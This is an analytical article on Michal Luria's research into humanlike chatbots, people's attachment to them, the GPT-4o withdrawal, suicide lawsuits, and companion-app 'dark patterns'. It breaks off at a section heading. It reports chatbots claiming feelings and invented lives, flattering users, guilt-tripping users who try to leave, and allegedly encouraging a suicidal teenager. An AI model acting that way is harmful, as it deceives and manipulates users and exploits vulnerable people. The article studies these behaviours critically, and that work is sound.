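# Michal Luria on people's emotional relationships with ChatGPT and other chatbots

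## Luria's work and why people respond to chatbots as social beings

Michal Luria works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines and react to them. She is a research fellow at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington, D.C., nonprofit that campaigns for civil rights and civil liberties in digital life. Since 2023 she has written and spoken for a general audience about chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. She argues that companies build chatbots to seem human, that their humanlike features trigger social and emotional reactions users can't stop, and that the bonds that sometimes form are one-sided. She wants designers to remove many of those features.

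Most of this depends on the claim that people respond socially to a machine that gives off social signals, even when they know it is a machine. The claim predates ChatGPT by about thirty years, and experiments testing it have had mixed results.

### From robots to chatbots

Luria began her research with robots, at the Media Innovation Lab of IDC Herzliya in Israel. She told Justin Hendrix in *AI Accountability and the Risks of Social Interfaces* (2023), a Tech Policy Press podcast, that the question there was how much empathy people feel for a physical object with some human characteristics.

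One such object was Kip1, a lamp-like desktop robot about 30 centimetres tall. *Design and Evaluation of a Peripheral Robotic Conversation Companion*, a 2015 paper by Hoffman, Zuckerman and colleagues, introduced the robot; Luria was the fourth of five authors. Kip1 monitored how loud a conversation was. It stretched upwards as if curious when people spoke calmly, and cowered and shivered when someone got loud. The team hoped that people who raised their voices would feel a little sorry for the robot and then think about the person they were talking to.

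The researchers tested Kip1 with 30 couples. Each couple picked a subject they seriously disagreed about and argued for fifteen minutes with the robot on the coffee table. For half the couples, the robot reacted to the argument. For the other half, it only made a slow breathing motion. Couples with the reacting robot looked at it far more often (42.6 times on average, against 24.4) and rated it higher on traits such as warmth and friendliness (3.62 against 2.61 on a seven-point scale). Couples in both groups hardly talked about it. One woman broke off mid-sentence, laughing, because the robot was looking at her. A man in another couple called it stupid and ignored it from then on.

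So a little well-timed movement was enough to make people credit a machine with more warmth, but Hoffman and colleagues conceded that they had not checked whether couples empathised with Kip1, or even read its gestures correctly. When couples rated how similar the robot was to themselves, the reacting version scored higher, but only 1.73 out of seven, close to the bottom of the scale. Kip1's fear was a motor routine, and the design worked only if people responded to it as though it were fear, which is very close to what Luria later complained about in chatbots.

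She moved to Carnegie Mellon University for a doctorate in human-computer interaction, where she widened her subject from robots to what she calls social agents: robots, voice assistants and chatbots that interact with people through social signals. Much of this work was still exploratory. In *Re-embodiment and co-embodiment* (2019), Luria, Reig and colleagues asked whether an agent should stay in one body, as a person must, or do things people can't, such as move from one device to another. They found that participants were comfortable with agents that moved, but had misgivings when a task required expertise or concentration. A workshop paper from the same year, Luria, Zoran and Forlizzi's *Challenges of Designing HCI for Negative Emotions*, is more cautious and treats the line between helping and harming an upset user as delicate. Her entry in an online computer science bibliography, *Michal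 Luria*, lists at least 29 papers up to 2023, including one from 2022 on ethical dilemmas in the design of social agents.

Luria described the change of outlook to Hendrix plainly. She had begun by being curious about how social technology could help people, and later became more sceptical "because it has these powers over people". By October 2022, when the WashingTech Podcast (2022) had her as a guest, she was at CDT. Her public work on chatbots since then runs as follows:

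- April 2023: an essay in Wired, "Your ChatGPT Relationship Status Shouldn't Be Complicated", which calls for chatbots with clearer social roles. Everything about the essay here relies on Luria's own account of it to Hendrix that month.
- August 2025: *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, an essay for Tech Policy Press in which Luria asks companies to strip the illusion of personality from their products.
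- 2025: an article with Amy Winecoff on chatbots and user engagement.
- May 2026: a CDT report by Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), on manipulative design. The Social Science Research Council's abstract puts the number of patterns at 37.
- August 2026: an interview with the audio producer Laura Karpas in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), again for Tech Policy Press.

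### The premise and where it comes from

In the August 2026 interview, Luria told Karpas that CDT's ongoing research finds nearly all users realise they are talking to an AI. "But that doesn't change how our brain works in response," she added. The 2025 essay makes the same point. Luria therefore doubts that disclosure, meaning a notice that the user is talking to a machine, will do much good, since hardly anyone believes otherwise.

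The idea goes back to Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, whose 1996 book *The Media Equation* argued that people treat computers and other media much as they treat people. Researchers call the theory CASA, for "computers are social actors". Reeves and Nass offered an evolutionary explanation: for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved in a richly social way was alive, and usually human, so the brain developed fast, automatic reactions to social behaviour and never needed to check whether the source was a machine. On this account, people can respond socially to a computer without believing that it has feelings. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, quotes the book's line that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic".

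The best-known experiment, which Nass and colleagues published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers in the way they are to interviewers. People rate an interviewer's performance more kindly when the interviewer asks them about it than when somebody else does. Stanford undergraduates used a desktop computer that taught them 20 facts about American culture, tested them with 12 questions, and then marked the test with comments praising its own teaching. Some students then rated the computer's teaching on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in the next room. If people see a computer as a mere tool, their ratings shouldn't depend on which machine they use.

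Students who answered on the tutor's own machine gave an average score of 5.6, against 4.5 from those who answered next door. Their answers also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. The students showed this courtesy even though the computer had no face or voice and called itself "this computer", never "I". However, each group had only ten students.

Other experiments found similar effects. People thought better of a computer labeled a teammate, according to the research review in *Talking body*, and preferred a computer that flattered them. They also liked a computer that praised other computers more than one that praised itself, according to the summary in *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*. They did so while denying that a computer deserved such treatment, which *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) takes as evidence that the reaction is automatic.

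Luria's other source is the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who approached the question through toys. The Tamagotchi, which went on sale in 1996, was an egg-shaped gadget with a digital creature on its screen that died if its owner neglected it. Owners knew it was not alive and looked after it anyway. In archive recordings that Karpas plays, Turkle explains that such objects push on "our evolutionary buttons", because humans have a built-in response to anything that seems to need care. People were then arguing over whether a machine could really understand anything. Turkle thought this was beside the point, since people "experience themselves as in a relationship" either way.

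### Kevin Roose, Bing and Alexa

Luria's main example of people responding to chatbots as social beings is Kevin Roose, a technology journalist who published a much-discussed conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. As Luria tells it, Roose asked the chatbot personal questions about how it saw the world, and the exchange overwhelmed him. She picked his case because he covers such programs for a living. If anyone should have been able to shrug off a strange conversation with one, she told Hendrix, it was him. She concluded that knowledge makes little difference, because social technology acts on the brain in a way that people "can't really control".

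One reporter's reaction is limited evidence for that claim. Roose's case shows that expertise does not fully protect people from being shaken by a chatbot. To show that it gives no protection, a study would have to compare him with people who knew less, who might have been far more disturbed or believed what the chatbot told them. It is also unclear how much of his reaction was social, since people can find a text upsetting without feeling that there is somebody behind it, as readers of horror stories do.

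Luria gave Hendrix two reasons why this happened with the chatbots of 2023 and not with Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which millions of people had been talking to for years. The first is that the newer systems are fluent. Older chatbots made grammatical mistakes and lost track of the conversation, so people could easily dismiss them as stupid. A program that follows a conversation from one topic to the next seems like an entity that knows what is going on, though Luria adds that it does not. The second reason is continuity. An exchange with Alexa, at least as it worked then, ended after one request and one reply. With ChatGPT, people can object to an answer and get another, so each turn builds on the last.

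In 2017, Luria, Hoffman and Zuckerman tested a voice interface similar to Alexa. For *Comparing Social Robot, Screen and Voice Interfaces for Smart-Home Control*, they had 42 students run a simulated home in four ways: with a touch screen on the wall, a phone app, a small robot called Vyo, and a loudspeaker that answered in the recorded voice of an Amazon Echo. In each round, the students copied random words from a list onto a whiteboard and stopped five times, when they heard a knock at the door, to do a chore such as turning on the dishwasher. Students felt least in control with the loudspeaker and had the poorest sense of what was going on in the house. They had the best sense of that with Vyo, which the team had deliberately designed to look like a device rather than a person or a pet. The study did not measure attachment, but its results fit Luria's view that a human voice giving one-off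 replies is very different from a conversation.

The contrast between chatbots and earlier devices such as Alexa shouldn't be overstated, because people responded to social cues from those devices too. According to MIT News' *Hey Alexa are you trustworthy*, researchers at MIT's Media Lab found that families were more likely to trust a smart speaker or home robot that showed some humanlike social behaviour.

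If fluency and continuity make ChatGPT a different sort of thing from Alexa, they make it even more different from the desktop tutor of 1994, which is awkward for Luria. *The User-In-Context Framework* notes that the research programme as a whole mostly involved single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules. People may well react much more strongly to a modern chatbot, but we can't tell from the old experiments how much more strongly, or whether it is the same reaction.

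### Does the premise hold up?

Nobody directly repeated the 1994 experiment until 2022, when Evelien Heyselaar of Radboud University in the Netherlands did so with the published scripts and 132 participants. Heyselaar did not find the original effect. People who rated the tutor on its own machine and people who rated it next door both gave it 5.7 on average. The study had enough participants for a good chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference, and the original difference had been large.

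Heyselaar notes that the experiment may be flawed because people today tend to assume that all computers are connected. Participants in the other room may have felt that the tutor could "hear" them there too, and been polite in both places. Both of Heyselaar's groups had almost exactly the same scores as the polite group in 1994, rather than the blunt one, which allows for this explanation. However, comparing raw scores across three decades and two student populations is shaky, and the simpler explanation is that people are no longer polite to desktop computers.

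Heyselaar's own explanation is that a computer that commented on a student's work was strange and new in the early 1990s and no longer is. Luria told Karpas that chatbots rely on "thousands of years of social interaction", and a reaction that old should not wear off within a generation. If Heyselaar is right that people were reacting to novelty, however, part of the problem Luria describes would shrink as people got used to chatbots.

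But the evidence for the novelty account is thin. Heyselaar sorts earlier studies by whether the technology was new at the time, and the sorting looks convenient. A text chatbot from 2003, which produced no effect, counts as familiar, while a lost robot asking for help in 2016, which did produce one, counts as new. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts the failed replication but still expects the effect to appear with chatbots, because they are recent and give much richer social cues than a desktop computer. The second reason seems better because it will still apply when chatbots are no longer new, but the paper's expectation has yet to be confirmed.

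Studies of robots also cast doubt on Reeves and Nass's bolder claims that people treat media as they treat people. People cooperate less with robots than with other people in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can help the other or exploit them. *One size fits all?* reports an experiment in which participants did not show robots the same small considerations that they showed humans. Luria's case, however, requires only that people still respond socially in some ways when they know the other party is a machine. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) offers more recent support for this, noting in its review of the research that users judge polite AI systems more trustworthy, even though there is no social understanding behind the politeness.

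But people can be polite to a machine, or trust it a bit more because it is polite, without being attached to it, just as they are polite to strangers they never think of again. The 1994 students spent one session with their tutor and the couples spent fifteen minutes with Kip1, so neither study could have detected a bond. Turkle's Tamagotchi owners are a closer match, since they came back day after day and minded when the creature died. However, they were attached because the toy needed their care, which ChatGPT doesn't. Turkle's argument applies most easily to companion chatbots, which companies sell for friendship or romance, when these say they need the user.

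Heyselaar also cites a study that looked directly for a bond by having participants chat with a chatbot for three weeks and rate the relationship repeatedly. They began with enthusiasm, but their ratings of intimacy and likability fell with each conversation. Luria could reply, perhaps rightly, that a more fluent chatbot would have held their interest longer. She could also say that averages hide the people she worries about most. She told Hendrix that teenagers and other vulnerable groups face more risk than someone like Roose, which makes sense only if people share the automatic reaction but differ in what develops from it.

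## Emotional deception and the harms Luria attributes to it

By August 2025, Luria's worry about humanlike chatbots had led her to argue that companies should stop chatbots from signaling feelings, memories and a life history that they don't have. She calls chatbots emotionally deceptive because of these signals, which she says developers add to keep people using the product. She argues that some users become attached, and that the attachment harms some of them.

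Some of the examples in her essay are small, such as a chatbot appearing to type or pause in thought, or including "I remember", "Ouch!" or "Wow" in a reply. Others are much bolder. Replika chatbots regularly declare their love for users, and a Meta chatbot commented in a Facebook group that it too had a "2e" child, meaning one who is both gifted and disabled.

These examples aren't equally deceptive. No chatbot has a child, and parents in that group could easily have thought the comment came from another parent. "I remember" is less clear, because some chatbots now store facts about a user and bring them up in later conversations. A typing signal may only show that an answer is on its way. Still, such touches can help a machine pass for a person. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, told some participants that they would be chatting with a person,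 when it was a program. To make this believable, the researchers delayed longer replies more and displayed "Jessie is writing..." during the wait. Only 37% of those participants believed they were chatting with a person.

Luria assumes without argument that chatbots have no feelings. De Freitas and colleagues do the same, and few of Luria's critics would object. But the part of her case that concerns feelings depends on this assumption, because if a chatbot did feel something, "Ouch!" might be honest. The Meta chatbot's child would be made up whether or not the chatbot had feelings.

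Her claim about motive needs more support than she gives it. Language models learn from human writing, so some of their "Wow"s probably come from there without anyone choosing them. It is also hard to see what Meta stood to gain from an imaginary child. But companies do adjust warmth on purpose. OpenAI (2026) has advertised improvements to ChatGPT's personality and settings for its warmth and enthusiasm. An expressive manner may also keep people talking. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), people given a version of ChatGPT with a deliberately expressive voice used it for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 minutes for a neutral voice and 4.35 for text.

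### When an update changes the chatbot

The first harm Luria lists is the distress people feel when an update changes a chatbot's "personality". The clearest case came on 6 and 7 August 2025, three weeks before her essay, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and about 13% complained that losing it had disrupted their work. "I lost Solace today," one user wrote. A student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*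 (2025) had "cried all morning".

OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o back within days, then retired it from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own substitutes as the date approached.

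It is hard to tell how many people were distressed. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, all of which had joined a protest, and people may exaggerate their grief in public. OpenAI's figure, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day by January 2026, understates how common attachment was. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that OpenAI had restored the model for paying users, and most people use ChatGPT for free. Even 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people, since *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) puts the service's weekly users at more than 400 million.

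The distress was real for some users, but it doesn't necessarily count against humanlike design. People grieve for pets and for friends who move away, and we don't usually conclude that they should never have become attached. Lai also finds that much of the anger was about losing the choice of model. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. This suggests that keeping old models available or giving people more warning could help without changing the chatbot's manner.

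Luria's remedy would also be an update that changes a chatbot's personality. Replika made a similar change in 2023 when it removed its erotic role-play features, and research that Lai reviews found that users took this as the death of their companion. If companies did as Luria asks, they would inflict the harm she lists first on everyone already attached to a chatbot, to spare later users. That could be justified, but she doesn't mention the harm to current users.

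### Trust, social skill and vulnerable users

Luria also thinks that attachment, even when it isn't deep, can lead people to put too much trust in what a chatbot tells them. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted ChatGPT more were more emotionally dependent on it after four weeks. But they asked about trust only at the end, so the trust could have led to the dependence or the dependence to the trust. Luria's claim is also about misplaced trust, which they didn't check for.

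Another harm she describes is social "deskilling". Unlike any real friend, a chatbot always agrees and adapts to its user's tastes, so people who get used to it might become worse at handling friends who argue or lose interest. As evidence, Luria cites some users who have raised the problem themselves.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) came closer to testing it in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned people to either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Overall, the two groups did not differ in social health, loneliness or relations with family and friends. During the first two weeks, chatbot users reported a growing wish to connect with other people. However, people presumably take longer than three weeks to lose a social skill. Consistent with Luria's account, the chatbot's influence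 on people's social lives seemed to depend on how humanlike they thought it was.

Luria says that teenagers, who have had little practice at relationships, and neurodiverse people "may be" more vulnerable. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Participants in the trials by Fang and colleagues and by De Freitas and colleagues were about 40 on average. In Fang and colleagues' trial, older people tended to end up more dependent, but we can infer very little about 15-year-olds from this. A survey of 1,060 teenagers, cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), found that 12% used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. Many teenagers are therefore exposed, but the survey result doesn't show that they are harmed. Luria cites no study of neurodiverse users, and neither trial examined them as a group.

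### The deaths and the lawsuits

Luria opens the essay with deaths that had been in the news that month. The Wall Street Journal had reported what it described as the first known murder-suicide to follow extensive conversations with a chatbot. The parents of a teenager who took his own life had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT acted as his "suicide coach". Reuters had reported that a cognitively impaired man died after falling on his way to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real and invited him to a New York apartment. Later in the essay, she mentions a Florida teenager whose suicide was blamed on his relationship with a Character.AI chatbot.

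Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, and the company said it would keep operating while it tried to sell the business. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license Character.AI's intellectual property. An AI-assisted radio news item, WTKS's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026), mentions a mediated settlement with the family of a teenager who died by suicide. Neither the settlement nor the bankruptcy establishes that a chatbot caused the death.

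The litigation against OpenAI has grown a great deal since the essay. Families have taken their claims to a San Francisco court (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 1 December 2026), where a single judge is handling 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter rules of product liability. Eight state attorneys general also sued the company in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

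Matthew Bergman, a lawyer involved in the San Francisco cases, sounds much like Luria when he accuses companies of deliberately putting "emotional intimacy over safety". But the allegations go well beyond false intimacy. One suit concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he brought up suicide. A chatbot with no personality could still give a suicidal teenager terrible answers, and removing "hmm" and "I remember" would not correct them. Luria could reply that the persona kept the boy talking, which is close to what the family alleges.

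The case Reuters reported supports her argument much more directly. If the account is right, the man set out because a chatbot told him it was real.

### What the trials show about loneliness and dependence

We need more than individual cases to learn how often attachment does harm. The most useful study is by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, who asked people to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Phang and colleagues, who describe the same trial, report that 2,539 people signed up and 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic, which made nine groups.

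By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average and spent slightly less time with other people. We can't learn much about chatbots from either change, because every group in the trial used one, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year might explain both.

The finding that seems to support Luria most is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less, and were more dependent on it. The link was strongest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, against 0.03 for loneliness. But people chose how much to use ChatGPT, so chatbots may make people lonely, or people who are becoming lonely may turn to chatbots. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which can't rule out the second explanation because someone's life can get worse during the month. Dependence was also low to begin with,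 at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

The researchers did assign the kind of chatbot, and those results go against Luria. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those with either the engaging or the neutral voice were less lonely and less dependent than those with text. People who were already dependent after the first week did particularly well with the engaging voice. But heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text. Fang and colleagues conclude that a more humanlike design does not necessarily lead to worse outcomes.

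Luria could make two good replies. First, none of the three versions was the sort of chatbot she wants. The text version was ordinary ChatGPT, and its replies were the most emotional, with 47% of its messages empathetic, against 43% with the engaging voice and 29% with the neutral one. So the trial only compared different humanlike chatbots. Second, comparing people who spent equal time may hide the harm. If an expressive voice hurts people by getting them to talk for longer, this method removes that effect. Phang and colleagues found that the most common set-up among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no assigned topic.

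Phang and colleagues also studied people using ChatGPT in their own time. They ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations to look for emotional content, surveyed 4,076 users, and followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for up to three months. Most of these heavy users almost never had emotional conversations, but for a small number, such conversations made up more than half of the total on some measures. Only a minority of those surveyed considered ChatGPT a friend. The study can't show why some heavy users had so many emotional conversations, but it suggests that Luria is right to worry about a minority whom averages conceal.

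De Freitas and colleagues found that chatbots relieve loneliness, at least briefly. In one experiment, they randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who knew they were talking to a chatbot. It fell by about the same amount among those who talked to a person, from 38.4 to 31.3, did not change significantly among those who watched YouTube, and rose among those who did nothing. The groups were small, with 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the human one.

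In a larger, week-long experiment, people were about six points less lonely on average after each day's chat than before it. However, loneliness also declined gradually over the week in a group that had no chatbot, so there is no sign that the benefit built up from day to day.

Another of their experiments comes closest to directly testing Luria's proposal. The researchers gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same model. The first was Jessie, a caring companion. The second was a formal "AI assistant" that gave no emotional responses and displayed "Processing your request, please wait" where Jessie's users saw that she was writing. The third could only do simple chores such as arithmetic. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, but did not fall with the third. Most of the relief disappeared along with the humanlike manner, but the assistant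 was cold as well as honest. Luria thinks a chatbot can support people without claiming to share their feelings, and the experiment did not include a kind chatbot that made no such claims.

More recent work is less favourable to chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a trial in which texting a randomly chosen peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion. The comparison wasn't quite fair, since the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. Luria fears this pattern, but a predictive link is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial.

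These findings are compatible if a conversation with a chatbot makes someone feel better for an evening, but a habit of such conversations takes up time they might have spent with friends. Randomized experiments support the short-term benefit. The evidence that habitual use reduces time with friends is still mostly correlational, and the one trial here that compared a chatbot with no chatbot for as long as three weeks did not find this effect.

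### Can people be deceived when they know it's a machine?

Luria accepts that nearly everyone knows they are talking to a machine. An obvious objection is that users who know this are not deceived, so it is fair to ask what the deception is.

People who know ChatGPT isn't a person may still wrongly believe that it enjoys their company or worries about them. Fang and colleagues found that participants who thought the chatbot was affected by their emotions were somewhat more dependent on it. A chatbot that tells users how much it likes talking to them encourages such beliefs, and it isn't clear that a notice saying it is an AI corrects them.

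But much of what Luria describes can happen without a false belief. De Freitas and colleagues' participants felt less lonely while knowing that Jessie was a program. By Luria's own account, people respond to chatbots automatically, whatever they believe about them. If so, "deception" is the wrong word for many of her cases, and "influence that people find hard to resist" would be more accurate. Such influence might be just as objectionable, but Luria would have to show that it does harm, whereas a lie is usually wrong even when it is harmless.

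Another objection is that adults are entitled to a comforting fiction if they want one, as many evidently do. De Freitas and colleagues found that 89% of Replika reviews mentioning loneliness were positive, compared with 64% of other reviews. In their first experiment, people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot than they had expected to, so warnings against chatbots may put off some people who would benefit.

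Luria asks for less humanlike chatbots "at least by default", so an adult could still ask for a companion with a personality. But she can fairly object that people who come to ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet get a friendly persona they never asked for.

Replika's users do ask for a fiction, so the defence is stronger in their case. But people can only choose a fiction if the company presents it as one. De Freitas and colleagues quote an advertisement in which Replika promises to make users feel heard "because it genuinely cares about you". This is a factual claim about the product, and it is false if Luria is right that chatbots feel nothing. Users also can't decide how long the fiction lasts, as people attached to GPT-4o found when OpenAI withdrew it.

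## Dark patterns in chatbot conversation

In May 2026, nine months after her essay, Luria and two colleagues at CDT developed its complaint into a list of 37 things that chatbots do, or might do, against their users' interests. Joshi and colleagues call them "dark patterns", meaning deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine a user's autonomy or well-being. The term fits Luria's argument better than "deception" did, because it also covers influence on people who know they are talking to a machine.

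Harry Brignull, a designer, coined the term "dark patterns" for website designs that trick people into doing things they might not otherwise do. Many cookie notices, for example, take one click to accept and several to refuse. A chatbot has few buttons, so many of its dark patterns would have to be in what it writes.

### From website tricks to a list for chatbots

Joshi and colleagues started from patterns that other researchers had described in fields such as online games, social media and virtual reality. They dropped any that couldn't apply to a chatbot and worked out how each of the others might appear in one. Then they looked for examples in news stories and by trying prompts themselves, and sorted the patterns into groups. The total is 37 if every name in their summary table is counted, or 33 if each row is counted once, because four rows hold two names each.

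The five groups cover the collection of personal data, misleading information, tactics that keep people chatting, false social and emotional connection, and pressure to spend money. For example, when the researchers told Meta's chatbot they had a secret, it replied "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although people working for the company may read chats. Replika sent one user blurred "romantic selfies" that only paying customers could see.

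Such examples show that a chatbot has done something at least once. Joshi and colleagues warn that the same prompt might get a different reply another day. A literature review can't show how often users meet each pattern or how much it harms them. It also reflects what earlier researchers chose to study. Sixteen of the 33 rows concern data or money, as one would expect from a search through shops and games. Only six concern emotional connection, the subject of most of Luria's writing.

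### False social and emotional connection

The first of those six, cuteness, comes from research on robots. It refers to looks that win people's affection so that they share more, stay longer or buy something. Joshi and colleagues point to the glamorised and hypersexualised default characters on companion services such as Kindroid. The idea that these looks get anyone to stay or pay is a guess, and the researchers accept that an attractive drawing need not deceive anybody.

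Playacting is the pattern closest to what Luria attacked in the essay. A chatbot playacts when it pretends to have memories, feelings or experiences, for instance by discussing a film it "watched". The practice is well documented. On Kindroid, companions have their own social media profiles, with posts and pictures, and premium subscribers can post on a companion's behalf. But Joshi and colleagues define playacting so broadly that a lot of ordinary chatbot talk would qualify, and they concede that some users want it.

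Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. The researchers consider it one of the few new patterns on the list. They connect it with a man whose chatbot reportedly convinced him, over several weeks, that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could change the world. A chatbot can be sycophantic without seeming human, and a search engine that only returned pages confirming what people already thought would have much the same fault.

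There may still be a link with humanlike design. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that training models to be warmer and more empathetic also made them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability. If that holds generally, a less warm chatbot would also be more accurate, and Luria could defend her remedy even to people who don't care whether a chatbot sounds human.

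The fourth entry is playing on emotion, which means using guilt or shame to change someone's decision. Joshi and colleagues pair it with "confirm-shaming", the old website trick of giving the refusal button a label such as "No, I like paying full price". Research on companion apps, discussed below, documents this pattern best.

The last two entries are hypothetical. In manipulation through personalisation, a chatbot would use what it knew about a person to choose its appeals. When someone was about to leave, for instance, it might bring up the loneliness they had once confessed to. Joshi and colleagues describe this only as a risk. In targeting the vulnerable, a company would exploit a low moment, perhaps by showing an advertisement to someone whose self-esteem had just fallen. They say they have no evidence of any company doing this. They still put it among the few patterns that companies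 should avoid entirely, which is a sensible warning but not evidence about current chatbots.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The best evidence for playing on emotion comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, who had also worked on the loneliness experiments with Jessie. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

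They then tested six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted them by hand. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies (37.4%) were emotional attempts to keep the user from leaving. Some accounts of the study give the figure as 43%, and its closing discussion says "nearly half", but only 37.4% matches the counts.

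The apps differed enormously:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The 37.4% figure excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The researchers had included it in the study because they expected it to behave better.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). Other replies hinted that the user would miss something, and in some the companion pleaded that it needed them. Joshi and colleagues write that 21% of "the responses" implied emotional neglect, meaning 21% of the manipulative replies, or about 8% of all replies from the five apps.

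To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the apps. All five kept people in the chat longer. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", after which people sent an average of 3.60 further messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral farewell. The much-repeated claim of a 14-fold increase comes from this comparison. People also stayed for 98 seconds after that line, instead of 16.

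The effect is real but brief, and the setting may have inflated it. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and they probably weren't in a hurry. Someone leaving to catch a train might not wait to hear what else the chatbot had to say.

The reasons people stayed complicate Luria's argument. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" line, which worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. Guilt explained none of the effect of any line. The weakest of the five was the line in which the companion begged the user not to leave because it existed solely for them, which drew an average of 0.93 further messages. A chatbot with no personality could also make people curious by holding something back. Joshi and colleagues show ChatGPT doing nearly that when it ends an answer with an offer to reveal more "if you want". Removing the humanlike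 manner would not stop this tactic. But guilt may require a long relationship, and nobody in the experiment had one with the companion.

Other results support her. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative line. About 43% of these people answered politely. Many of them softened their exit to avoid offending the chatbot, and some reassured it. "You take care of yourself too," one wrote. This is the automatic courtesy that Nass's team claimed to find in 1994, and here it delayed people who were trying to leave. Others were less gentle, and one wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Three-quarters of those who replied said again that they were going.

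Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, studied the screens around the conversation in companion apps. They found 489 such apps in Apple's and Google's stores and went through 30 step by step, from signing up to deleting the account. Two showed a message, written as if by the companion, pleading with the user not to leave the chat and suggesting that leaving would be "cruel". Neither app was among the ten most-reviewed. When the user tried to delete a Replika account, the app showed the companion with its arms crossed and the words "Is this the end?"

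The figures of two in 30 and 37% can't be compared directly, because Brigham and colleagues counted apps whose exit screens displayed pleas to stay, while De Freitas and colleagues counted replies to a goodbye in the chat. Brigham and colleagues are also more careful with the term "dark pattern". They call humanlike design a "potential" dark pattern and say that researchers still need to find out how users understand it. Both studies leave out general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, so neither shows how often those chatbots try to keep users from leaving.

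### Which patterns people notice

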